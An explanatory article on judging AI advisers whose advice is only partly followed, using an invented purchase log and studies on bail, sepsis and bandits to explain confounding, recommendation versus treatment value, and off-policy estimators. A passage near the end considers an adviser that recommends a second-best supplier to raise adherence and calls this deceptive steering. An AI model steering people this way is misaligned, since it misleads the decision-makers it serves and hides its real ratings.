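# How to judge an AI adviser whose advice was only partly followed

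## Why can't an adviser's successes and failures simply be counted?

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an action to a decision-maker, the person or organisation that chooses what to do and is free to reject the advice. Judges get such recommendations about bail, doctors about drug doses, and health managers about how much medicine to send to each clinic. After some months there is a record of what the adviser recommended, what people did and how it turned out. Whoever pays for the adviser will want to use that record to judge whether the adviser is reliable. A poor but obvious way to do this is to compare how often things went well when people took the advice with how often they went well when people did not. The reasons it is poor come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates what an action causes from what merely happens alongside it.

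### Recommendation, action, outcome

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommends one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of the PSA in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random.

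A simple count doesn't separate four things: the recommendation (A), the action the judge takes (D), the outcome (Y), such as whether the arrested person later misses a court date or commits a new offence, and the outcome that the judge's other option would have had. A potential outcome is what would happen in a given case under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Every arrested person has two, Y(1) under cash bail and Y(0) under a signature bond. The judge's order determines which one can be observed, and the other is the counterfactual. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study also select which outcomes enter the data.

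Adherence is the share of recommendations that the decision-maker carries out, and an override is a decision to do something other than what the adviser recommended. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts in hospital ordering systems, according to the studies that *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reviews. When the action is a quantity, adherence is a matter of degree. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that recommended how much of each product to send to each health facility. District managers could override its recommendations. The average gap between the recommended and invoiced amounts, on a normalised scale, was zero in one district and 0.109 in the district that departed furthest from the advice.

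A log normally records only that an action matched the advice, so high adherence need not mean that the advice had much influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave the counts for the bail trial in an earlier version of their paper. The judge's order matched the PSA recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (76%) when the judge saw the recommendation, and in 659 of 943 cases (70%) when it was hidden. So most of the orders that a log would list as "followed" would have matched anyway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices with 400 participants, how close people ended up to the AI's recommendation depended mainly on how close they had been before they saw it.

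### A log of 1,000 purchases

In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 purchases. For each one, an AI adviser recommends one of two suppliers, and a buyer at the company orders from either that supplier or the other. A purchase succeeds if the goods arrive on time and without defects. Half of the purchases are routine, such as printer paper or standard bolts, and half are unusual, such as a part the supplier must make from a drawing.

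| Kind of purchase | Buyer followed the advice | Buyer ignored it and used the other supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Routine (500) | 360 of 400 succeed (90%) | 90 of 100 succeed (90%) |
| Unusual (500) | 60 of 100 succeed (60%) | 200 of 400 succeed (50%) |
| All (1,000) | 420 of 500 succeed (84%) | 290 of 500 succeed (58%) |

In the bottom row, the success rate is 84% when buyers followed the adviser and 58% when they ignored it. That gap of 26 percentage points is not enough to conclude that the adviser's choice of supplier raises the success rate by 26 points, or that the company lost about 130 good deliveries (26% of 500) because buyers ignored the advice.

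The gap is much smaller in both upper rows than in the bottom row. Routine purchases succeed 90% of the time with either supplier. Unusual ones succeed 60% of the time with the recommended supplier and 50% with the other. The bottom row's gap is wider because 80% of the purchases that followed the advice were routine, compared with 20% of those that ignored it, and unusual purchases go wrong more often with either supplier.

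This difference in mix can produce a gap by itself. Suppose the adviser were useless, and unusual purchases succeeded half the time with either supplier. The followed column would then contain 360 routine and 50 unusual successes, or 410 out of 500 (82%), while the ignored column would stay at 58%, a gap of 24 points. If unusual purchases succeeded 60% of the time with either supplier, the figures would be 84% and 66%, a gap of 18 points, even though the advice still made no difference. Estimating how the company would have done if it had always followed the adviser is a separate calculation that needs its own assumptions.

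This problem is called confounding, a difference between followed and ignored cases that itself affects the outcome. In the log, the confounder is the kind of purchase. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) give the standard medical example in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so an analyst who ignores how sick they were may conclude that the treatment kills people when it helps them. Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistic can confirm that an analyst has measured every confounder. Someone who knows the field has to make that judgement.

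Confounding can even reverse a comparison. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, describe a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a less invasive procedure through the skin. Open surgery succeeded more often with both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often across all patients (78.0% against 82.6%). This happened because surgeons had used the less invasive procedure on most of the small stones, which are easier to remove by either method. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The purchase log is a milder case, since the adviser's apparent advantage shrinks but does not reverse.

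The propensity is the probability that the decision-maker follows a recommendation in a given kind of case. Here it is 0.8 for routine purchases (400 out of 500) and 0.2 for unusual ones. If the two propensities had been equal, both columns would have held the same mix of purchases, and the bottom row would have compared like with like in that respect. Overlap means that decision-makers sometimes follow the advice in every kind of case to be judged. The log has overlap because buyers followed the adviser in 100 of the unusual purchases. If they had never done so, the log would hold no evidence about how the recommended supplier handles unusual orders.

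Real records often contain few cases in which people did what an adviser recommends. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system built from hospital records. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and sorts patients' conditions into 750 states. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reported that in 513 of these states doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less, which leaves few patients from whom to judge the recommendation.

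Gottesman and colleagues show what can happen when there is no overlap. They trained a similar algorithm on sepsis records, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data contained many bad results for aggressive treatment and almost none for minimal treatment. Minimal treatment therefore looked better, even though doctors had hardly ever tried it on these patients.

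### People choose when to follow

A commuter uses a navigation app on quiet Sundays but relies on her own knowledge of the back streets on the evening of a football match. Her journeys with the app are quicker, but that may be only because the roads are quieter. The buyers in the log were similarly selective about when they followed advice, as are many real decision-makers. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a study of criminal sentencing which found that the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice.

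In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses that their system, the AI Clinician, would have recommended. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that much the same pattern appears when researchers replace the AI with a random rule or a rule of giving no drugs at all. The no-drug rule produces this pattern because the patients whose treatment departs furthest from it are those on the highest doses, and doctors give the highest doses to patients who are already in danger. Since the pattern would appear for almost any adviser, it is weak evidence for the AI Clinician. The developers also had evidence from a statistical estimate of the system's value, and in 2019 they stressed that they had tested it only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready for use at the bedside.

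An early, clear demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that between 1966 and 1969 enrolled men who had survived a heart attack. Among those who received a placebo, the men who took their pills regularly survived more often than the men who did not. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, put the difference in five-year survival at 10.9 percentage points. Since the pills contained no drug, the likely explanation is that men who keep to a prescription differ in other ways from men who don't. In 1980 the original researchers tried to remove the difference by adjusting for the men's health at the start, and failed. Murray and Hernán also adjusted for what happened to the men during the trial. That reduced the difference to 2.5 points in their first attempt and to almost zero in the main analysis of their second,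 although the margin of error there was about 12 points in either direction. So a careful analyst with rich data can sometimes correct for differences between people who follow advice and people who don't. But the trial had 39 measurements on each man before it began, while the only difference the purchase log records between purchases is whether they were routine or unusual.

Selection can also make a good adviser look bad. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) studied primary care physicians who wrote their own plan for a test case and then saw an AI's recommendation. They left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, though some of the unchanged plans may have already matched the AI's. If the company's buyers had similarly relied on the adviser mainly for unfamiliar purchases, the advice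 they followed would have included many hard cases, and the adviser would have looked worse in a raw count than it was.

An adviser may also give better advice in some kinds of case than in others. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. When the researchers then gave critical care physicians simple recommendations from the system in complex cases, the physicians chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. If people override advice like this where it is weak, the recommendations they follow will largely be the better ones, and the success rate of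 those is a poor guide to the rest.

### The other outcome is missing

A man ignores a friend's advice to take the train. He drives, hits traffic and arrives an hour late. He can't tell from his own journey whether the train would have been late too, though he may well tell himself that he should have listened.

The 210 failures in the log's ignored column are all failures of the supplier that the adviser did not recommend. They do not show that the recommended supplier would have done better, and the 290 successes in that column do not show that the advice was bad. Even a success in the followed column is ambiguous, because the other supplier might have delivered just as well. Each of the 1,000 purchases has two potential outcomes, one for each supplier, and the log records only the outcome for the supplier that the company used. Keeping the log for longer does not help, because every new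 purchase will also be missing an outcome.

In the bail trial, the missing outcome depends on which way the judge departed from the advice. In 162 of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. The record shows how those people behaved on a signature bond, but not how they would have behaved on cash bail. In another 70 cases, the judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond. For those people, we don't know how they would have behaved on a signature bond, which is what the PSA is designed to predict.

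Scoring an adviser only on the cases in which the action matched the advice can mislead, because those cases may differ from the rest. In the dispute over the AI Clinician, critics calculated from past records that a rule of giving no drugs would mostly have outperformed the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied in 2019 that the calculation excludes every patient who received a drug, and so tests the rule only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the same flaw didn't explain their own system's good score, because it recommends higher doses of vasopressors on average than doctors give, whereas a bias towards healthy patients would have pushed it towards recommending no drugs. That is a fair answer to the specific charge, but it doesn't show how patients whose doctors did something else would have fared under the system's advice.

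### A heeded warning removes the event

Some advisers attach a forecast to the recommendation, such as an 80% chance that a delivery will arrive on time. Two common ways to check forecasts against events are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80 out of 100 deliveries with an 80% forecast should arrive on time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the delivery is on time and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is late. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25 regardless of events.

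Both checks become less reliable when people act on the forecast. Suppose someone warns a cook that the milk is about to boil over, and the cook lifts the pan in time. The warning was good, but it counts as a wrong forecast because the milk didn't boil over.

Suppose the adviser in the purchasing office puts the chance that a shipment will be late at 90%. The buyer telephones the supplier, who moves the goods to an earlier lorry, and they arrive on time. The forecast scores 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1, even though it helped the company. If the buyer instead cancels the order and goes to the other supplier, the company learns how the replacement order turns out but never whether the cancelled shipment would have been late, so it can't score the forecast.

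Hospital alarms raise the same difficulty. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System alerts clinicians to patients who may be developing sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of the system covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. If prompt treatment saved some of those patients, counting an alert as right only when the patient deteriorates would label the alerts that helped save them as false alarms. Clinicians also decided which alerts to answer quickly, so part of the difference could come from which patients they treated promptly, unless the study's comparison fully accounts for that.

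## What should the score measure?

Suppose we could see both potential outcomes of all 1,000 purchases in the log, so confounding no longer mattered. "Is the adviser reliable?" would still have several correct answers, because the people who ask it have different decisions to make.

### One log, several true answers

The policy value of a rule is the average outcome if the company applied that rule to every case. Suppose that, for routine and unusual purchases separately, each supplier would have succeeded as often on the purchases that went to the other supplier as it did on its own purchases in the log. Always following the adviser would then give 450 successes in the 500 routine purchases (90%) and 300 in the 500 unusual ones (60%), or 75% overall. Always doing the opposite would give 450 and 250, or 70% overall. The buyers actually achieved 420 + 290 = 710 successes, or 71%.

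| Who is asking | Comparison they need | True values |
|---|---|---|
| A director who may let the adviser place orders by itself | Always follow, against present practice | 75% and 71% |
| A developer who wants to know if the adviser picks the better supplier | Always follow, against always do the opposite | 75% and 70% |
| A buyer with a routine order | Recommended supplier, against the other | 90% and 90% |
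| A buyer with an unusual order | Recommended supplier, against the other | 60% and 50% |
| A finance officer deciding whether to keep paying for the adviser | Present practice, against the same buyers with no adviser | 71% and unknown |

The director stands to gain 40 successful deliveries per 1,000 purchases, far fewer than the 130 that the raw gap of 26 points suggested. All 40 would come from the 400 unusual purchases in which buyers ignored the advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a real case of this comparison, a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha. Merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

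The finance officer's question is harder and takes a trial to answer, because it depends on how often the buyers would have chosen the better supplier for unusual orders without an adviser. They would have achieved somewhere between 70% and 75%, so the advice may have gained the company one point, or lost it as many as four if it put buyers off a supplier they would otherwise have used.

The table also shows why the success rate of an adviser's choices is a poor measure of what the advice is worth. The choices succeed 90% of the time for routine purchases, where the advice makes no difference, but only 60% of the time for unusual ones, which account for all of the advice's value.

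### The advice and the action

Two of these quantities have formal definitions in work on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, studies the version in which the program only recommends and somebody else acts. Write W for what the program can observe about a case and π for the rule that turns W into a recommendation. C is the decision-maker's response, which turns each possible recommendation into an action, and Y(x) is the potential outcome under action x. With E for the average over cases, the two values are:

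- recommendation value (REC): E[Y(C(π(W)))]
- treatment value (TRT): E[Y(π(W))]

The two formulas differ only in the C. The first gives the average outcome when people receive the recommendations and follow or override them as they normally would. The second gives the average outcome if every recommended action were taken. For the adviser in the log, the recommendation value is 71% and the treatment value is 75%.

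Della Penna adds a third objective, inference (INF), which is to report accurately how uncertain an estimate of a chosen target is. The analyst wants a range that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point as the data come in. A company could then check the figures every week and stop collecting data whenever it liked without making the stated range misleading. This objective would suit an auditor who has to defend a figure but doesn't have to choose an adviser.

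The paper's algorithm, BRACE (short for "bandits with recommendations, abstention, and certified effects"), can pursue any of the three. It starts by making recommendations at random. To estimate the recommendation value, it averages the outcomes that follow each recommendation. To estimate the treatment value, it also accounts for how much the recommendations changed what buyers did. Suppose BRACE recommends the better supplier for a random half of the unusual purchases and the other supplier for the rest, and buyers use the better supplier in 20% of the first half and none of the second. The success rates will be about 52% and 50%. If moving 20% of orders to the better supplier adds 2 points, moving all of them should add 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points, which is the true difference.

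This step assumes that the difference between suppliers is the same in purchases where buyers listen and purchases where they don't. It also multiplies chance errors by five here, and would multiply them by a hundred if buyers listened only 1% of the time. When adherence is too low for a stable answer, BRACE reports a very wide range and names no best treatment.

If decision-makers carry out every recommendation, the two values are equal. Otherwise they can conflict, as Della Penna proves with an example. A clinician can tell which of two treatments suits each patient, but the program can't, and each treatment suits half of the patients. One of the program's two messages leaves the decision to the clinician. It has a recommendation value of 1, because every patient gets the right treatment. The other message leads the clinician to give everyone the first treatment. Any rule the program could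 impose directly would give all patients the same treatment, so no such rule has a treatment value above 1/2.

But the clinician deserves most of the credit for that perfect score. If the hospital replaced the clinician with someone who had to guess, the same message would score 1/2. A recommendation value measures an adviser together with a particular group of users, so it may not hold for other users.

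In one of Della Penna's simulations, the best available recommendation was worth 0.69 in the existing workflow, while the best treatment rule would have been worth 0.90 if someone could have applied it directly. In another, programs learned from the treatments people received instead of the recommendations that led to them, and settled on recommendations worth 0.66 when the best was worth 0.81. The simulations were designed to separate the value of a recommendation from the value of a treatment rule, so they show that the gap can be large but not how often it is large.

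Which value matters depends on what will happen next. If the same clinicians will keep using the same system, their future patients have reason to care about the recommendation value. A regulator who wants guidance that will still hold after a hospital changes its procedures has reason to care about the treatment value. Della Penna argues that neither should be the default and that the choice between them should come before the choice of algorithm.

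### When the best decision is not the best advice

Buyers in the log followed only 20% of the recommendations for unusual purchases. Suppose the buyers know and like a third supplier. It would succeed in 55% of unusual purchases, and buyers would accept it 80% of the time if the adviser recommended it. When buyers reject either recommendation, they use their usual supplier, which succeeds 50% of the time.

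In unusual purchases, recommending the best supplier gives a success rate of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%, and recommending the third supplier gives 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54%. Switching to the third supplier therefore raises the success rate over the whole log from 71% to 72%. But if buyers always followed the advice, recommending the third supplier would give 72.5%, compared with 75% for the best one. So an adviser that recommends the third supplier has a higher recommendation value but a lower treatment value than one that recommends the best supplier.

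According to McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a second-best recommendation generally gives better results if the gain from higher adherence outweighs the loss in quality. Here, recommending the second-best supplier raises adherence by 60 percentage points, and each extra acceptance is worth 5 points more than the buyer's usual choice, a gain of 3 points. In the 20% of cases where buyers would have accepted the best supplier anyway, the result is 5 points worse, a loss of 1 point. The net gain is 2 points, from 52% to 54%. The paper's formal theorem assumes that people accept better actions at least as readily as worse ones, which would rule out its own example of a complex procedure that people rarely follow and a simpler one that is nearly as good. The arithmetic doesn't need that assumption.

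The example depends on adherence varying with the recommendation. If buyers accepted every recommendation 20% of the time, recommending the best supplier would still be the best advice, because low adherence would shrink the benefit of every recommendation in the same proportion. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet make this point about one-off decisions. Their main result is that in chains of decisions, even constant adherence can turn good advice into bad advice.

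In one model of partly followed advice, the decision-maker follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what he or she would have done anyway. Suppose an adviser recommends that a doctor start a new treatment, which works well if the doctor also follows the next piece of advice. If the doctor starts the treatment and then goes back to old habits, the patient does badly. Those habits were harmless before because they never led the doctor to that treatment.

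Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work through a five-state example with this structure. When each later reward counts half as much as the one before, the doctor's usual practice scores 0.50 and following all of the advice scores 0.55. Following half of it scores 0.275. Even at 90% adherence the score is 0.455, lower than with no advice, and the advice only helps above 95%. They also prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, some decision problems make the harm from ignoring partial adherence arbitrarily large, compared with giving no advice. With different rewards, the same model gives the opposite result, and a mixture of habit and advice scores higher than either alone.

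How much partial adherence matters depends on what people do when they ignore the advice. In a simulation about repairing a machine, advice that didn't account for partial adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair anything. The loss was about 4% when the operator had a more sensible habit, which included repairing a broken machine. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) builds the same dependence into a simulation of drivers following another car, and scores each recommendation by the whole range of actions that drivers take in response.

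Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing the recommendation that gives the best result after allowing for deviations. In their model, such advice never does worse than the existing practice, provided there is a good estimate of that practice and at least a lower limit on adherence. When adherence is close enough to 1, the advice that would be best if always followed needs no adjustment.

For this company and these buyers, an adviser that makes such adjustments and recommends the third supplier leads to more successful deliveries. But it is a worse source of information about suppliers, and it misleads the buyer if it presents the third supplier as the one most likely to succeed. A buyer who trusts it completely gets a 55% chance of success when 60% was available, because the advice was adjusted for more sceptical colleagues. If the other buyers came to trust it as much, the company would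 lose 2.5 points overall by sticking with the adjusted advice. The log would also be harder to interpret, since readers could no longer tell from a recommendation which supplier the adviser rated highest.

The adviser could avoid the deception by showing all three forecasts (60%, 55% and 50%) and explaining that it suggests the third supplier because buyers are more likely to use it. If this changed how buyers respond, the adviser would have to redo the calculation. But the alternative is to steer people without their knowledge, and Della Penna notes that people in a trial may not want better outcomes achieved that way. They may prefer a rule they can understand and contest.

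Caution is also needed in practice because McLaughlin and Sinchaisri assume that the human knows nothing relevant that the algorithm doesn't. If buyers avoid the best supplier because they have heard that its factory is about to close, the 60% is wrong for those orders, and so is any advice the adviser bases on it.

### Counting the expert's time

Success rates don't measure the work of dealing with advice. Having two radiologists read every scan improves accuracy but is uncommon in the United States, largely because of the cost. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) uses this example to argue that an adviser's value should account for the time and effort the expert spends using it. The paper considers experts who reach their own decision before seeing the AI's. Advice can improve their decision only when it contradicts them, and contradictions take time to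 resolve.

Their measure of expected loss for a decision has three parts. If p is the probability that the expert accepts the advice, the loss is

p × (loss from the adviser's choice) + (1 − p) × (loss from the expert's choice) + α,

where α is the cost of resolving a disagreement and drops out when the two agree. The value added is the expert's loss when working alone minus this loss.

Suppose that, without advice, the buyers would have chosen the less successful supplier for all 500 unusual purchases. The adviser disagrees each time, and the buyers accept its advice 100 times. Each acceptance raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the company gains ten successful deliveries, one for every 50 disagreements. If each disagreement takes a buyer 15 minutes, every extra success takes twelve and a half hours of work. That may be worthwhile for a part that keeps a factory running,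 but not for a replacement door handle. In routine purchases, where the suppliers are equally good, disagreements take up buyers' time without improving the outcome, so the adviser would do better to keep quiet.

Wolczynski and colleagues call an adviser reliable if it does not reduce the value the expert would deliver alone, even when it has nothing useful to add. An adviser that never contradicted anyone would pass this test, so they also aim for the adviser to add as much value as possible. The purchase log can't show whether the adviser is reliable in this sense either, because it doesn't record what the buyers would have chosen on their own.

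The study tested the idea with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. One adviser was designed only for accuracy and gave advice on every decision. Another took into account the expert's strengths, willingness to accept advice and the penalty for disagreement, and gave advice only when the expected net benefit was positive. In one heart disease setting, the expert alone was right 83% of the time and the accuracy-only adviser 78%. That adviser made the expert's results worse even when disagreement carried no penalty. The selective adviser, which used the same type of model, either added value or avoided the loss. In other settings, the accuracy-only adviser was more accurate than the expert, but its advice could still reduce value if the penalty for disagreement was high enough.

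Being more accurate than the expert was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an adviser to be useful. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the simulated experts followed behavioural rules drawn from earlier studies and the researchers built the selective adviser around the same factors they then used to score it.

One of their cases shows how an adviser can improve more diagnoses by disagreeing less often. The simulated doctor diagnosed heart disease correctly in 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about both. The selective adviser contradicted this doctor less often than the accuracy-only adviser did, but its contradictions were more accurate and it stated them with more confidence. The doctor accepted more of them, and more of the final diagnoses improved. The stated confidence was the share of past cases in which the rule behind the advice had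 been right, so the adviser could become more persuasive without exaggerating, by choosing when to contradict the doctor.

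## How can a decision log show what always following the advice would have achieved?

A director considering whether to let the adviser place orders by itself needs to know the treatment value, which is the success rate the company would have if it always used the recommended supplier. But the log comes from buyers who followed only half of the advice. Estimating the value of one decision rule from data that another rule produced is called off-policy evaluation.

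The earlier figure of 75% came from assuming that the log's success rates for each kind of purchase were exact. Off-policy evaluation gives the same figure, still works when purchases differ in dozens of recorded ways, and shows how uncertain the figure is.

### Replay

The simplest method averages the outcomes of only those cases in which the action matched the advice. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) calls this replay and tests it on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one of about 20 news articles for each visitor. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors an article picked at random and recorded whether they clicked, producing about 40 million events. To evaluate a different way of choosing articles, the researchers kept the events in which it would have picked the article that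 the visitor actually saw. Yahoo was also using one such method live on other visitors during those ten days, and its click rate in replay was very close to its live rate on every day.

Replay worked because Yahoo picked the articles at random. With K articles to choose from, every event has a 1/K chance of being a match, whoever the visitor is, so the matching events are a fair sample of all events. However, replay discards (K − 1)/K of the data, or 95% when there are 20 articles.

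The buyers in the purchase log did not choose at random when to follow the advice. Replay would keep the 500 purchases where they followed it and give the same misleading 84% as the raw count. If the buyers had tossed a coin for each purchase, replay would have kept about 250 routine and 250 unusual purchases and given a figure close to 75%.

If an adviser learns as it goes, a single replay of the log can be misleading, even with random data. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks at its first case and then makes either the right choice every time or the wrong one, depending on what amounts to a coin toss. Its average score is 0.5, but any single replay gives 1 or 0, however long the log is. Averaging many replays solves this. The three ordinary learning algorithms they tested were much steadier, with a standard deviation across 100 runs of at most about 2.4% of the average.

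### Giving rare cases more weight

A school sends a questionnaire to equal numbers of primary and secondary parents. If 80% of the primary parents reply but only 20% of the secondary parents do, the school can correct the balance by counting each primary reply 1.25 times and each secondary reply five times. Inverse probability weighting does the same for a decision log, counting each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed.

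Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give a general formula. For the rule "always follow the adviser", it reduces to

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ × Yᵢ / eᵢ),

where n is the number of purchases, Σ means adding up over all of them, Fᵢ is 1 if the buyer followed the advice on purchase i and 0 if not, Yᵢ is 1 if the purchase succeeded and 0 if not, and eᵢ is the propensity. In the log, the propensity is 0.8 for routine purchases and 0.2 for unusual ones, so the estimate is

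(360/0.8 + 60/0.2) / 1,000 = (450 + 300) / 1,000 = 75%.

Dividing by the probabilities of ignoring the advice, instead of the propensities, gives the value of always doing the opposite: (90/0.2 + 200/0.8) / 1,000 = 70%.

With only two kinds of purchase, an analyst could get these answers by averaging within each kind. But a real log might record the price, season, buyer and order size, so hardly any two purchases would be alike. Weighting still works because a statistical model can estimate each purchase's propensity from all these details together.

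### What the weights cost

In the weighted calculation, the 100 unusual purchases in which buyers followed the advice count for as much as the 400 routine ones, so luck in a few of them can move the answer. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information, and the usual formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the log, that is

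1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5²) = 1,000,000 / 3,125 = 320.

So the 500 followed purchases give about as much information as 320 would. If the log is a sample of the company's purchases in general, the 95% range around the estimate of 75% runs from about 70% to 80%. The director's expected gain over present practice is 4 percentage points, with a range from just below zero to a little over 8. Even if buyers had no hidden reasons for their overrides, 1,000 purchases would not be quite enough to rule out that always following the adviser gains nothing.

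Precision falls quickly as adherence nears zero. The next table shows what would have happened if buyers had followed fewer of the 500 unusual recommendations, with the routine purchases unchanged.

| Unusual recommendations followed | Weight on each | Effective sample size | Effect of one unusual delivery on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 320 | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 20 | 94 | 2 points |
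| 5 | 100 | 20 | 10 points |
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 50 points |
| 0 | none | no estimate | none |

If buyers had followed the advice on only one unusual purchase, the estimate would be 95% if that delivery arrived in good order and 45% if it didn't. If they had followed it on none, the formula would still give 45%, because it would have no cases to reweight and so would add no successes for unusual purchases, but the true value could be anything from 45% to 95%. The analyst can then either restrict the question to routine purchases or persuade some buyers to try the advice on unusual ones.

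The same problem can occur with large sets of medical records. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the records of 44,894 Korean patients to train programs to recommend drugs after a stroke. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and Rhee rejected weighting as a way to evaluate the recommendations.

### Adding predictions to the weights

Chance can also make the weights add up to the wrong total. Suppose the analyst knows that the propensities are 0.8 and 0.2, but buyers happen to follow 120 unusual recommendations instead of 100, and 72 of those purchases succeed, which is still 60%. Plain weighting now gives (450 + 360) / 1,000 = 81%. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of purchases, which gives 810 / 1,100 = 73.6%, much closer to 75%. Unlike plain weighting, it can never give a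 success rate above 100%. It has a slight bias in small samples, but this shrinks as the data grow. Analysts often cap the largest weights as well, which steadies the estimate but reduces the influence of the cases for which the log has least evidence.

Instead of weighting cases, the analyst can use an outcome model to predict how each of the 1,000 purchases would turn out with the recommended supplier, then average the predictions. A model that predicts 90% for routine purchases and 60% for unusual ones gives 75%. This estimate varies less by chance than a weighted one, but it's only as good as the predictions. A model that ignored the kind of purchase would predict 84% for everything, the same as the raw count. The analyst also has to fit the model to cases in which people followed the advice, so the predictions are least tested where people usually refused it. Relying on a program's predictions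 about its own recommendations is especially unwise. In Rhee's experiments, these were 5 to 131 times as high as estimates from a separate model fitted only to evaluate the recommendations.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses weighted data to correct it. If mᵢ is the model's predicted chance of success for purchase i with the recommended supplier, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + (Fᵢ / eᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)].

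The first term is the prediction, and the second is the prediction's error multiplied by the usual weight. The error is known only where the buyer followed the advice.

The poor model predicts an 84% chance of success for every purchase. For the 400 routine purchases where buyers followed the advice, it predicts 336 successes, but there were 360. The 24 extra successes, weighted by 1.25, add 30. For the 100 unusual purchases where buyers followed the advice, it predicts 84 successes, but there were 60. The 24 missing successes, weighted by 5, subtract 120. The net correction is −90 successes in 1,000 purchases, or −9 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 84% to the correct 75%.

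Now suppose the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity at 0.5. The predictions match the average result for each kind of purchase, so the errors for each kind add up to zero, and they still do when multiplied by the wrong weight.

| Propensities | Outcome model | Weighting alone | Model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong (84% for all) | 75% | 84% | 75% |
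| Wrong (0.5 for all) | Right | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong (0.5 for all) | Wrong (84% for all) | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Dudík and colleagues prove the general result behind the table, which is that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average of the proportional error in the propensity times the error in the prediction. If either error is zero everywhere, so is the bias. If both are small, the bias is smaller still. For example, a 10% error in the propensities combined with a 10-point error in the predictions gives a bias of about one point.

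They also tested the estimators on nine public datasets where the right answer for every case was known. For each case, they chose an action at random and hid the results of the other actions, and they repeated this 500 times. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust one had smaller errors overall. The outcome model alone had a much larger bias. However, the researchers knew the exact propensities because they had set them, and nobody knows these when people decide for their own reasons whether to take advice.

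### What must be true of the log

Weighting is only reliable if the log records every confounder, meaning anything that affected both whether the advice was followed and the outcome. If a buyer ignored the adviser because of a rumour about a strike and the log doesn't mention the rumour, the estimate can be wrong. Outcome models and doubly robust estimators have the same problem because they use the same records.

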